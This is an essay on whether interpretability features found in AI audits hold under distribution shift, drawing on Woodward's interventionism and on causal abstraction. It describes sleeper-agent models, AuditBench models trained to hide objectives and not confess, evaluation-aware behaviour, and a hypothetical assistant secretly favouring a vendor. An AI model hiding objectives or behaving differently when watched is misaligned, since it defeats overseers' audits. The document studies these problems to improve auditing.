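# Invariance under distribution shift as a standard for features in AI auditing, between pragmatism and realism

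## The auditing problem and three views of what a feature must be

Alignment auditing means investigating an AI system for hidden or unintended behaviour. An auditor can question the system and study its answers. An auditor with access to the system's internals can also look for a pattern in the computation that accompanies the behaviour, then use it to detect or suppress the behaviour. The evidence for such a pattern comes from a limited set of inputs, but the people who rely on the audit want to know about untested inputs. Researchers disagree about what the pattern must be for the auditor's finding to hold on those inputs.

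### Activations, features and how researchers find them

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each token has a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and each layer computes new lists from the previous ones. These numbers are the model's activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write this as a recursion in which a(0) is the input, layer l computes a(l) from a(l−1), and the last layer's activations are the output.

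A list of d numbers is a point in a d-dimensional space, so researchers can speak of directions in that space. They turned to directions because single entries in the list, the neurons, proved hard to interpret. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that one neuron often responds strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. A direction combines many neurons in fixed proportions and can track a single concept more cleanly.

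A feature is a direction, a subspace (a plane or its higher-dimensional counterpart) or a learned dictionary element in a model's activations to which researchers attach a meaning. Definitions vary. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) considers defining a feature as any function of the input, any interpretable property of the input, or any property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. It uses the third definition but warns against settling on one too early. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) defines features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, meaning that they cannot be split into anything simpler. Joshi and colleagues count any subspace as a feature and leave its meaning to further evidence, while Barez and colleagues also require that its activation predict a concept and be causally relevant to it.

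Some of the confusion arises because "feature" can mean either a state inside a model or what that state represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) borrows a distinction from the philosophy of mind between a representation's vehicle, the state inside the system, and its content, the outside condition that the state represents. A direction in activation space is a vehicle, and the meaning researchers attach to it is a claim about its content, which may be wrong.

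A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property off a model's activations. The researcher collects activations for inputs with known labels and fits weights W and an offset b, so that Wh + b predicts the label from the activation h. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 example in which MacDiarmid and colleagues probed a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as a sign that the year is 2024, and then follows a dangerous policy. The probe needed no examples of the trigger or the policy. MacDiarmid and colleagues recorded activations on short exchanges in which a user asks whether the assistant is doing something dangerous and the assistant answers yes or no. They averaged the activations for each answer and used the difference between the averages as the probe's direction. Projecting activations onto this direction separated triggered from normal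 inputs with an AUROC above 99%, which means that a random triggered input outscored a random normal one more than 99 times in 100. They explained that the two groups of activations lie so far apart that many directions would separate them.

High probe accuracy shows that the activations hold the information, but does not show whether the model uses it. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. A powerful probe can also succeed by fitting noise, so careful researchers train the same probe on random labels and report how much better it does on the real ones.

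Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require the researcher to know in advance which property to look for. It is a network trained to approximate activations as a weighted sum of a few elements from a large learned dictionary. An encoder turns the activation h into a much longer list of coefficients z, one for each dictionary element, and a decoder D rebuilds h from z. In the standard version, training minimises ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total size of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two.

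The dictionary comes without labels, so researchers look at the texts on which an element is most active and propose a meaning. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) recalls a well-known case, an element for the Golden Gate Bridge that researchers identified in Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. Each label is a hypothesis, and according to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), the critical test is whether it distinguishes the intended property from its alternatives. An element that seems to stand for the Golden Gate Bridge might instead respond to suspension bridges in general, or to San Francisco.

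### Reading, steering and ablation

Reading a feature means measuring how active it is on a given input without changing the model's computation. The sleeper-agent probe is an example.

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding or removing a feature while the model runs. In the simplest version, the researcher adds a multiple of the feature's direction v to the activation h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. When researchers steered Claude far enough towards the Golden Gate Bridge element, it talked only about the bridge and even identified itself as the bridge. In work closer to safety, Arditi and colleagues published a refusal direction in 2024. It is the average activation over prompts that a model refuses, minus the average over matched prompts that it complies with. Moving the activations along this direction can strongly change the model's tendency to refuse.

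Ablation means disabling part of a model, or deleting a feature from its activations, to learn what that part or feature contributes. In the older form, researchers switch off neurons and see which abilities get worse. To delete a feature with direction w, they subtract the component of the activation vector h that lies along w, which leaves h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w. Suppose w separates positive from negative sentiment. If the model judges film reviews less accurately after the deletion, the deleted information contributed to its judgements. An unchanged score is harder to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the model may hold the same information elsewhere or reach the same result in another way.

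Success at one of these operations does not imply success at the others. A feature may predict sentiment, be useful for steering it, or mediate the model's own decision about it, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* treats these as separate claims that need separate tests. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about refusal. A researcher who finds activations in a layer that correlate with refusal can conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can also conclude that the intervention works under the tested conditions. Neither finding shows what will happen under a new jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's refusals.

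### Hidden objectives and audits

A hidden objective is a goal that shapes a model's behaviour, differs from the goal the model appears to have, and is not disclosed by the model. Researchers train models to have such objectives so that they can practise finding them. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained one such model and asked teams who did not know its objective to find it.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the exercise to 56 models. The researchers implanted fourteen behaviours using two training methods, then trained the models in one of two ways not to confess, since many would otherwise admit the behaviour when asked. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in many answers and are closer to habits than to goals, while others, such as secret loyalty to a country, may appear only in specific contexts.

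A language-model agent then acted as the auditor. It investigated each model and then made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any guess captured the planted behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used an auxiliary model to write varied passages of raw text for the audited model to continue. Tools that work on activations helped less. Five of them raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. SAEs brought little benefit on any type of model.

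The agent's SAE tool drew its features from 50 generic prompts. If a hidden loyalty stays dormant until a certain country is mentioned, the corresponding feature may be inactive on all 50. The reported figures also cover only the search for features, and an auditor who finds a promising one still has to decide how far to trust it.

### Ordinary shift and the shift that activates an objective

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs on which someone tested a claim and those to which they apply it. Many shifts are ordinary, as when a researcher fits a sentiment probe on film reviews and then uses it on restaurant reviews. The topic and vocabulary change, and accuracy may fall. The researcher can collect and label some restaurant reviews and measure the probe's accuracy on them.

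Hidden objectives pose a different problem, because the new inputs may contain the conditions that activate the objective. For the sleeper agent, the condition was the year. An auditor could test it on a thousand topics, all dated 2023, and never observe the dangerous policy. More topics with the same date would not help, and the auditor cannot deliberately sample the missing condition without knowing or guessing what it is.

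Testing a model can change how it behaves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when there were signs that it was being evaluated, and Barez and colleagues recount how researchers used a steering vector to suppress this awareness and observe what the model would otherwise do. An objective that is active only outside evaluations would be hard to catch by running more evaluations. But a steering vector can stop working without raising an error, and a monitor built on an SAE feature can miss dangerous activations if the feature no longer tracks its concept.

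### The purchasing assistant

In a hypothetical case, a company uses a language model as a purchasing assistant. The assistant appears to look for the best offer but has a hidden objective of favouring one vendor. Auditors examine its activations and find a feature, V, that is active when that vendor is among the options. They have tested V in three environments: shopping advice, code review (where the vendor's software may be one of the choices) and business planning. An environment is one set of conditions, such as a task type or deployment setting, in which someone tests a relation. The company now intends to let the assistant make purchases on its own.

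V's activity in the vendor's presence is weaker evidence of favouritism than it looks, because an honest assistant also has to keep track of which vendors are on the list. Steering and ablation can help decide whether V is involved in favouritism or only in this bookkeeping, at least in the environments where the auditors use them. In deployment, the model handles orders and stock levels instead of people's questions. Its power to spend money there could also activate the objective, perhaps through some part of the model other than V.

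Whether the auditors can rely on V depends on what they think a feature must be. Realists about features think that some features are the model's own units of computation, regardless of who describes the model or why. Williams and colleagues do not share this view, but they find it assumed in the field's talk of "ground truth" features and of carving networks at their joints. Pragmatists about features think that a feature is justified by what it lets people do, and that there is no further question about whether it is real.

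Two research programmes are similar to these views but not identical to them. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* sets the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. Nanda (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, reports that his team at Google DeepMind has moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and now measures its progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the problems researchers ultimately want to solve. A researcher could pursue full understanding without believing in a single correct set of features, or work on proxy tasks while believing in one.

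The third view takes its standard from the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account of causation, which holds that one thing causes another if manipulating the first would change the second. Invariance is the degree to which a relation continues to hold under such manipulations and, in the wider sense, under changes in background conditions. Joshi and colleagues come close to this view when they ask what structure is "invariantly recoverable" from the evidence and set aside what entities exist.

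A realist would say the auditors can rely on V if it is one of the units the assistant computes with. A pattern that exists only because of the auditors' method would give them no assurance beyond the three environments. A pragmatist would let them rely on V if it works on well-chosen tasks, for instance if watching V exposes favouritism in trial purchases better than simpler methods do. The pragmatist sees no further question about whether V is a real part of the assistant's computation. On the invariance view, the auditors can rely on V to the extent that its causal relations stay the same, meaning what activates V and how V affects the assistant's choices. They would have to show that these relations still hold when the assistant buys on its own.

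## How the interventionist account grades causal claims

James Woodward developed interventionism, the account of causation behind the invariance view, in his 2003 book *Making Things Happen* and in papers before and after it. He requires little for something to count as a cause, but he also compares causal claims by how much could change before they stopped holding. An auditor needs that comparison to know whether a finding extends to new conditions.

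### Interventions and the common-cause case

Woodward (2001), in *Law and Explanation in Biology*, starts from a dispute about whether biology has laws of nature. Biological generalisations have exceptions and depend on the course of evolution, yet biologists use them in explanations. Woodward answers that a generalisation can explain without being a law, provided it is invariant under at least some interventions.

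An intervention on X with respect to Y is a causal process that changes X directly and changes Y, if at all, only through the change in X. The process also must not correlate with other causes of Y, except those on the causal path from X to Y. Woodward has an ideal experiment in mind, such as a drug trial in which a coin toss decides who gets the drug. If doctors gave the drug to the healthiest patients instead, a high recovery rate would be weak evidence that the drug works, because their choice of patients would correlate with health, another cause of recovery. The definition does not mention human action, so a natural process counts as an intervention if it meets these conditions.

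Woodward's main test case is a common cause, in which X causes both Y and Z, and neither Y nor Z affects the other. Smoking, for instance, causes both yellow fingers and lung cancer. Suppose for simplicity that Y = 2X and Z = 3X. Then Z is 1.5 times Y whatever value X takes, so anyone who observes Y can predict Z exactly.

If a researcher raises X from 1 to 2, Y rises from 2 to 4 and Z from 3 to 6. This changes Y, but it is not an intervention on Y with respect to Z, because X also affects Z directly. To intervene on Y, the researcher needs something like a randomising device that sets Y independently of X and has no direct effect on Z. If the device sets Y to 10 while X stays at 1, Z stays at 3, rather than rising to the 15 expected from the correlation between Y and Z. Woodward concludes that the correlation is not invariant under any intervention on Y or Z.

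The correlation between Y and Z is nevertheless stable. X does not appear in that relation, so a change in X counts as a change in background conditions, and the correlation holds through all such changes. Woodward adds that it also holds under changes in the price of tea in China. He infers that stability under many changes is not enough to make a relation explanatory, and he equates explaining with representing causal relationships. Even if doctors confirmed the link between yellow fingers and lung cancer in a hundred cities, bleaching a patient's fingers would have no effect on the lungs.

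His most extreme example is a regularity from cosmology that holds throughout space. Every region has a background radiation of 2.7 kelvin. But the regions match because of conditions in the early universe. If someone could alter the radiation in one region, the others would stay the same.

The feature V in the purchasing assistant could be in the same position. The vendor's presence on the list might activate V and, by a separate route, produce the favouritism. V would then predict favouritism in every environment where both routes operate. Adding such environments to the audit would not reveal the mistake of treating V as a cause of the favouritism, though intervening on V could.

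### A threshold and a scale

Whether X causes Y at all is a different question from how good the causal claim is, though the two are easy to confuse. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, answers the first with a minimal condition. X causes Y in background circumstances B if and only if some intervention that changed X from one value, x₁, to a different value, x₂, would change Y from one value, y₁, to a different value, y₂.

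The word "some" makes this condition easy to meet. In an example from Franklin-Hall's *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (2014), tickling causes laughter because changing the amount of tickling would change the amount of laughter in some circumstances, even though it wouldn't for people who are comatose or extremely angry. She points out that one sort of intervention in one particular background is enough. Someone who learns only that X causes Y has therefore learned very little about where else the relation holds.

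Woodward also considers a stricter condition, under which every intervention that changes X from x₁ to x₂ must change Y from y₁ to y₂. He thinks neither version is more correct. He generally uses the weaker one, because many causal claims that people ordinarily accept would be false under the stricter one.

Woodward's interventionist account treats the quality of a causal claim as a matter of degree. His example is a spring that obeys a version of Hooke's law, F = −kX, where X is the spring's extension, F is the force with which it pulls back, and k is a constant for springs of that sort. The law gives the correct force for any extension between two limits. Beyond the upper limit, the force is no longer proportional to the extension, and the spring may break. The law also fails at extreme temperatures, and many other springs don't obey it at all. Woodward still thinks the law can explain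 why this spring pulls with the force it does, as long as the law holds for the actual extension and under some range of interventions that would change the extension. He grants that this explanation is shallow. A deeper one would use generalisations that hold under a wider or more important range of interventions.

Woodward's account therefore has both a threshold and a scale, and he defends it against the philosopher Sandra Mitchell, who has only a scale. Mitchell places every generalisation on one continuum, according to how stable its background conditions are across space and time. The conservation of mass-energy sits at one end, and a stock example of an accidental truth, that all the coins in Goodman's pocket are copper, sits at the other. Woodward replies that the coin generalisation explains nothing, not even weakly, because putting a silver coin into the pocket would not turn it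 into copper. The spring law is above the threshold, though low on the scale.

Woodward and Mitchell also differ over whether the disrupting conditions have to occur. Mitchell's stability depends on the conditions that actually obtain across space and time, while Woodward's invariance depends on what would happen if conditions changed, whether or not they ever do. A law for a rare kind of spring may apply in only a tiny part of the universe and still hold under a wide range of interventions there. Conversely, a regularity may have no recorded exceptions only because nothing that would break it has happened yet. The same may be true of a relation that an auditor has never seen fail.

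Invariance also differs from confidence, because it concerns physical changes in the system, and a relation can have it or lack it without anyone knowing. The philosopher Brian Skyrms used the term resiliency for how little someone's degree of belief in a proposition changes as they take on other beliefs. Woodward distinguishes resiliency from invariance with the proposition that no human beings live on other planets of the solar system. Most people would keep believing it through many changes in their other beliefs, but a colony on Mars would make it false.

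For Woodward, a generalization used to explain changes in one population need not hold in others, which matters for audits of a single model. Mendel's law of segregation states that half of an organism's gametes carry one member of each gene pair and half carry the other. The law has exceptions, since some gene variants end up in more than half of the gametes, but biologists can still use it to explain how gene frequencies change in a population that conforms to it. For that purpose, the law must continue to hold in that population when the initial frequencies change, or when one genotype becomes more or less fit. By the same reasoning, a claim about one assistant has to hold for that assistant under changed conditions, but its failure in other models would not count against it.

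### Interventions on the cause and changes in the background

The spring law can fail in two ways that call for different tests. If someone stretches the spring too far, the law fails under an intervention on its own variable X. If someone heats the spring, the law fails because of a change in the background, since temperature is not in the formula. Testing one kind of change gives no information about the other, so an engineer could try every extension at room temperature and still not know how the spring behaves in an oven.

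Woodward's terms for this distinction vary. Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, note that in places, including the 2003 book, he uses "invariance" only for a relation's holding under interventions on its own variables, and "stability" for its holding under changes in other factors. Elsewhere, as in a 2010 paper, he uses "invariance" to mean stability. His 2001 paper has elements of both uses, since it defines invariance by interventions on the variables in a relation but later describes the spring law as relatively invariant partly because it holds under many changes in background conditions. When "invariance" is used widely enough to cover both, stability is the part that concerns background conditions.

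Defining stability requires a definition of the background, which Blanchard and colleagues take from a 2006 paper by Woodward. A state of affairs is a background circumstance for the claim that X causes Y if no value of X or Y conveys explicit information about whether it obtains. For example, pressing a car's accelerator makes the car speed up only if the pedal is properly connected to the motor. The values "pressed" and "not pressed" convey nothing about the connection, so it is part of the background.

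On this definition, the background depends on how someone words the claim. If an engineer writes a new law for the spring with temperature as a second variable, temperature is no longer part of the background, and heating the spring becomes an intervention on a variable in the law, even though the spring itself has not changed. Someone can therefore make a claim more stable by rewriting it, which can be useful but can also be a cheat.

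Stability also differs from causal strength, which is how much the cause raises the probability of the effect. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the usual measures of strength are averages over a population, and the same average can result from very different patterns. Suppose patients fall into groups of equal size. One treatment raises the chance of recovery by 40 percentage points in every group, while another raises it by 80 points in half the groups and has no effect in the rest. Both average 40 points, but the first relation is more stable because it holds in every group, so a doctor with a patient from a new group would have better reason to expect the first treatment to work. Blanchard and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer explanations built on the more stable relation even when the average strengths are equal.

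### Breadth and guidance

A medical example that Woodward borrowed from other researchers shows how one causal claim can be more stable than another. In it, a gene g causes its bearers to do risky things. Mary has the gene and went bungee-jumping yesterday. One could explain this by claiming that gene g causes bungee-jumping or that it causes risk-taking. Both claims meet the threshold for causation, but the first holds only where the person can afford a bungee jump and lives near a place that offers one. The second holds wherever some risky activity is available, including reckless driving.

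The second example concerns cholesterol. Its low-density form is a major risk factor for heart disease, while its high-density form is largely harmless. John has heart disease and a high level of low-density cholesterol. We could explain his disease by saying that high cholesterol causes heart disease, or that high low-density cholesterol does. The second explanation is better, again because it is more stable. The claim about cholesterol in general fails in an important background circumstance, when the cholesterol is high-density.

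Blanchard and colleagues argue that the two improvements are different in kind. They define a causal claim G as broader than another claim G′ when G holds in all the background circumstances where G′ holds and in some others as well. The claim about risk-taking is broader than the claim about bungee-jumping. But the claim about low-density cholesterol is no broader than the claim about cholesterol in general, because low-density cholesterol is the only kind that causes heart disease, so the two claims hold in the same circumstances. The low-density claim is better because it states a condition on which the relation depends and which the general claim leaves out, a virtue that Blanchard and colleagues call guidance.

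They admit that calling the type of cholesterol a background circumstance may seem to stretch the term, although it fits the definition. The example also shows that the threshold is less sharp than it looked. Whether an intervention that raises cholesterol leads to heart disease depends on which type it raises, so the claim that high cholesterol causes heart disease is true on Woodward's weaker condition but false on his stricter one. The more guiding claim avoids this problem because it specifies which intervention has the effect.

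The same claim can often be made either broader or more guiding. Replacing "bungee-jumping" with "risk-taking" makes the claim about bungee-jumping broader, and adding "where bungee-jumping is available and affordable" makes it more guiding. Which change is better depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know what the gene does across a whole population will prefer the broader claim, but someone who runs a bungee-jumping site and wants to predict who will turn up needs the more guiding one.

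Making a causal claim more reliable sometimes means leaving out cases where the cause does produce the effect. Blanchard and colleagues imagine a treatment that usually works for patients with variant A of some gene. It cures some patients with variant B and makes others worse, and there is no manageable way to state which patients it will cure. The claim that the treatment causes recovery also covers the variant-B patients it cures. The restricted claim, that it causes recovery in patients with variant A, leaves them out, but a doctor can use it to decide when the treatment is safe to give. A doctor who most wants to avoid harm should use the restricted claim, even though it misses some cures.

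According to Blanchard and colleagues, earlier theories of good explanation each captured only one of the two virtues, guidance or breadth. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003) captured guidance. They measured an explanation's depth by how many questions it answers about what would have happened if things had been different. By this measure, Newton's second law explains a fall from the tower of Pisa more deeply than Galileo's law of free fall, because it includes the Earth's mass and so shows how long the fall would have taken if that mass had been different. Ylikoski and Kuorikoski (2010) captured breadth by looking for explanations that would remain correct if the background changed.

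Knowing a mechanism, the intermediate steps by which a cause produces its effect, can lead to a broader causal claim or provide guidance. Pregnancy sometimes causes pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lung, by causing thrombosis, the formation of blood clots. Smoking and birth control pills can also cause thrombosis, so discovering this step leads to a broader claim, that thrombosis causes pulmonary embolism. When one nerve cell passes a signal to another, it releases transmitter molecules, which cross a gap and bind to receptors on the second cell. There are hardly any realistic circumstances in which the molecules cross the gap without the first cell having released them, so claims about the individual steps are no broader than the claim about the whole process. But someone who knows the steps can tell where the signal might fail, for instance when a drug already occupies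 the receptors, and Blanchard and colleagues count this as guidance.

Both virtues help people carry a causal claim from one situation to another. A broad claim is likely to hold in the new situation, so its user can worry less about the details, while a guiding claim may hold in very few situations but lets its user check whether the new one is among them. An auditor facing a distribution shift could use either, and how much an audit should state about its conditions depends on the decision it supports.

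### Comparing ranges that overlap

The definition of breadth ranks two claims only when one range contains the other. Suppose one spring obeys its law between 0 and 40 °C and another between 10 and 30 °C. The first law is more stable with respect to temperature, and we can say so without knowing what the springs are for. If the second spring instead obeys its law between 20 and 200 °C, each law holds at some temperatures where the other fails, so the definition does not rank them. The second range is longer, but the first spring is still the better choice for a kitchen scale, while the second is better for an oven.

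One can compare the lengths of two temperature ranges because temperature has a unit, but changes of topic, task or user have no unit. Blanchard and colleagues concede that comparison is difficult where ranges only partly overlap, and that it may be impossible without a way to measure the number and relative importance of the circumstances. Even the number is unclear, because "code review" can count as one circumstance or as one for each programming language.

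Invariance can settle only some questions without reference to purposes. Woodward insists that it is objective, a matter of how the world is and not of anyone's beliefs. That is right about each individual circumstance. Whether a spring obeys its law at 150 °C, for example, does not depend on who wants to know. But the ranking of overlapping ranges depends on which circumstances people care about, and Woodward allows for this when he describes deeper explanations as invariant under a wider "or more important" range. A pragmatist can fairly claim the ranking as the pragmatic part of the theory.

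In an audit, which circumstances matter depends largely on the intended deployment. If V affects the assistant's choices in shopping advice and code review but not in live purchases, and another feature affects them only in live purchases, the company should want the second feature. That judgement is easy because the company knows it will let the assistant buy things. Deciding how much weight to give to circumstances that nobody has thought of is much harder.

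### Choosing a level of description

Causal claims can also differ in how finely they describe the cause, and Franklin-Hall argues that interventionism cannot determine which description is right. Her main example, borrowed from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, is a pigeon trained to peck at targets of any shade of red and at no others. The pigeon sees a scarlet target and pecks. Most people think the peck is better explained by the target being red than by its being scarlet, because the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red too.

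In 2010 Woodward tried to justify preferences like citing red rather than scarlet as the cause of a pigeon's pecking. He required a good cause to be proportional to its effect, with each state of the cause corresponding to exactly one state of the effect, and vice versa. Franklin-Hall answers with a variable that has just two values, scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and doesn't peck at cyan, so these values correspond to the effect as well as red and not-red do, and proportionality gives no reason to prefer red.

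Requiring the values of the cause to exhaust the possibilities would rule out the pair of scarlet and cyan, which omits all other colours, but this requirement is too strong. Suppose the pigeon would also have pecked if someone had offered it food, tickled its chin or electrically stimulated its cerebellum. The most exhaustive cause is then "red target or food or tickling or stimulation", with "none of these" as its other value. No scientist explains things this way. An ecologist explaining why an area has few rabbits will mention a boom in the fox population, not that there was "a fox boom or a flood or human hunters or rabbit influenza".

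Stability seems to offer a remedy. Each way of making the pigeon peck has its own background conditions. The red target works only if there is light, and the food may work only if enough air circulates to carry its smell. The claim that lumps these causes together depends on all of their conditions, so it is less stable than the claim about red. If a good explanation has to balance exhaustiveness against stability, the best one might lie somewhere in the middle.

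Franklin-Hall then shows how to get around the balance by attaching to each item on the list every background condition it needs. The cause becomes "red target with enough light and an intact nerve pathway from the eye, or food with enough circulating air", and so on through every complete circumstance in which the pigeon would peck. This variable has two values, covers every possibility, and has no background conditions left to fail, so she reckons the claim is as stable as the laws of physics. However, it explains almost nothing about why the pigeon pecked on this occasion. In an audit, the counterpart would be a "feature" defined as whatever state of the model leads it to favour the vendor. Such a feature would be perfectly invariant but useless for finding anything.

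She traces the trouble to the variables, since interventionists accept anything as a variable if it can take at least two values. She sees two ways to narrow the choice. One is to require that variables stand for natural properties, which would commit the theory to metaphysics that Woodward wants to avoid. The other is to appeal to human interests or practices, as the philosopher John Campbell does when he prefers variables that people can presently manipulate. A realist about features would be drawn to the first and a pragmatist to the second.

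Woodward, an interventionist, concedes that his 2010 formula fails because it requires the states of cause and effect to match one to one. He accepts both the pair of scarlet and cyan and an example from Shapiro and Sober as counterexamples. In the latter, a function gives Y = 6 both when X = 3 and when X = 22, so the states do not match one to one, yet there is nothing wrong with the claim that X = 3 caused Y = 6. Woodward's new version drops the one-to-one requirement. Among claims that pass the minimal condition, we should prefer those that more fully represent how the effect depends on its causes, other things being equal. The claim about red is better than the claim about scarlet and cyan because someone who knows only the latter cannot tell what the pigeon would do on seeing crimson or green.

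Woodward also compares only explanations that people can actually produce. In the mid-1950s the physicist Richard Feynman said that he did not understand superconductivity, although he had helped to create the fundamental theory that governs the electrons involved. An explanation that existed only in principle was no use to him. This restriction also seems to exclude Franklin-Hall's last variable, since nobody could list every complete circumstance in which a pigeon would peck. She might object that this makes the best explanation depend on human limitations. Woodward has an answer in a comparison with mathematics, where human abilities influence which proofs people write down, but whether someone has produced a valid one is an objective fact.

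Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, answers the objection more directly. He takes the aim of explanation to be identifying interventions that would have changed the outcome. The explanation in terms of red implies everything that follows from the pair of scarlet and cyan, and more. Moving from red to the lumped cause, by contrast, also loses information. The explanation in terms of red implies that changing only the target's colour would have prevented the pecking. The lumped explanation leaves this open, since it is compatible with a tickle having caused the pecking. An intervention that sets the lumped variable to "none of these" has to control the tickling and the feeding as well as the colour.

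The explanations are related much like the springs. Red gives all the information that scarlet and cyan give, and more, so it is better without qualification. The information from red only overlaps with the information from the lumped cause, so the theory does not require us to prefer the lumped cause. Blanchard appeals to the aim of explanation to argue that red is actually better, because it is specific enough to identify the factor that someone could have changed and abstract enough to cover all the ways in which pecking depended on that factor. His argument also applies to the variable with the background conditions built in, which likewise doesn't show what a change of colour alone would have done.

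These replies spare interventionists from having to recommend absurd descriptions, but they still allow more than one good description, as Woodward himself says. A researcher could describe the target by its exact shade and add a rule that maps every shade of red to pecking and every other colour to not pecking. This captures the pigeon's behaviour just as fully as "red" does, and Woodward's new principle permits either description. Similarly, two auditors could divide a model's activations into different features and both arrive at true and equally complete causal claims.

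## What has to stay the same inside a model

Two auditors who divide a model's activations into different features are still studying the same computation. The weights (the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input) stay fixed after training unless the company trains the model further, so the network applies the same operations to a shopping question as to a purchase order. A new deployment may bring new instructions, documents or tools, but these reach the network as input. A distribution shift therefore doesn't change the rules by which one layer's activations produce the next.

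### Where a claim about a feature can break

A network differs from a spring whose law fails in an oven, because heat changes the metal, whereas a shift in the inputs leaves the weights unchanged. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that in one sense researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model, because they can explain everything it does by its weights, its activations and the functions that connect them. They can also measure and change these quantities exactly, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy. But a description with billions of numbers does not help an auditor decide whether an assistant favours a vendor. The auditor needs a claim such as "V causes favouritism", which mentions one feature and leaves out nearly everything else in the activations.

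The background of a claim about a feature is everything the claim leaves out, and it varies with the input. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, v − u), where v and u are the activities of two features, and a higher result makes some behaviour more likely. On every tested input, u is 0, so raising v from 0 to 1 raises the result from 0 to 1, and a researcher concludes that v drives the behaviour. On a new kind of input, u is 1, and the same change in v leaves the result at 0. The neuron's formula has not changed, but the researcher's claim fails because it depended on u being 0, a condition the researcher did not state and may not have known about.

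### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one. The low-level model L might contain every neuron in a network, while the high-level model H has a few variables that people can understand. An alignment between the two gives each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables, discards the rest, and translates the settings of each group into values of its high-level variable.

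H is an abstraction of L if changing some neurons in L, running the network and translating the outcome gives the same result as translating the change first and making it in H. In symbols, τ(L after i) = H after ω(i) for every intervention i in an agreed set, where τ translates states and ω translates interventions.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that compares shapes. Its input is two pairs of shapes, and each shape is a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The correct output is True if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then whether the two answers agree. Geiger and colleagues chose the network's weights by hand so that it would follow this algorithm. They aligned each of the two intermediate answers with four neurons in the first hidden layer.

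An interchange intervention tests such an alignment. The researcher runs the network on a source input and records the activity of the aligned neurons, then runs it on a base input while setting those neurons to the recorded values. Suppose the base is pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square, and the source is square, pentagon, triangle, triangle. Only the first pair matches in the base and only the second in the source, so the network outputs False for both. The researcher then copies the values of the neurons for the second pair from the source run into the base run. Under the algorithm, the network should now treat both pairs as matching and output True, and it does. The 81 possible inputs give 6,561 combinations of a base and a source for setting one intermediate answer, and 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources for setting both. Geiger and colleagues provide code to verify that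 the network and the algorithm agree in every case.

V is a feature rather than a group of neurons, and the method works on directions in activation space as well as on neurons. In another example from Geiger and colleagues, two neurons hold two input values along axes tilted by 20 degrees. Neither neuron matches either value on its own, but rotating the axes back recovers both. Researchers can therefore rotate the activations, make the swap and rotate them back. Geiger and colleagues report that this also works for a network trained on the shape task. The algorithm is not apparent from the network's weights, but a learned rotation shows that the network aligns with it.

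The auditors of the purchasing assistant could record V's activity on a request that lists the vendor and insert it into a request that does not. If V has the role they think it has, the assistant should become more likely to favour the vendor. They would also have to sort V's continuous activity into "baseline" and "high", much as "red" covers many shades. This grouping is safe only if the values within each group have the same consequences.

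*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) extends the theory to what it means for a physical system to carry out a computation. The answer depends on which translations between levels one accepts, and the paper recommends approaching such questions through generalisation and prediction. By that standard, an alignment that fits every tested request still needs to be checked on new ones.

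### What an accuracy score leaves open

Most trained networks do not match an algorithm exactly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Formally, it is an expected value under a probability distribution P over interventions. Researchers set P by choosing which base and source inputs to use, and nothing in the network determines that choice.

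The choice of test inputs can hide a serious failure. Suppose an algorithm correctly predicts the assistant's output in 99% of swaps between shopping requests but in only 50% of swaps between purchase orders. With the same network, algorithm and alignment, the accuracy is 98% if purchase orders make up 2% of the test and 50% if they make up all of it.

Geiger and colleagues treat this dependence as useful, because users can fit the measure to their situation. For safety, a description might need to be perfectly faithful on some kinds of input but could contain errors on others. They also mention using the largest disagreement over all the interventions instead of the average. A single bad swap is then enough to give a poor score, but only if that swap is included in the set of interventions.

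The theory also limits which interventions make sense. In Geiger and colleagues' construction for interchange interventions, a setting of the aligned neurons has a translation only if some input produces it. An auditor who steers V to ten times its natural maximum may create a state that no request would produce, and H makes no prediction about that state. A "high" value of V should therefore be one that V reaches on real requests.

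New inputs can also make the abstraction fail. A purchase order might produce a setting of the neurons that the auditors have already translated as "the vendor is among the options" when the vendor is not. No translation of those neurons could then be right for both this order and the earlier inputs.

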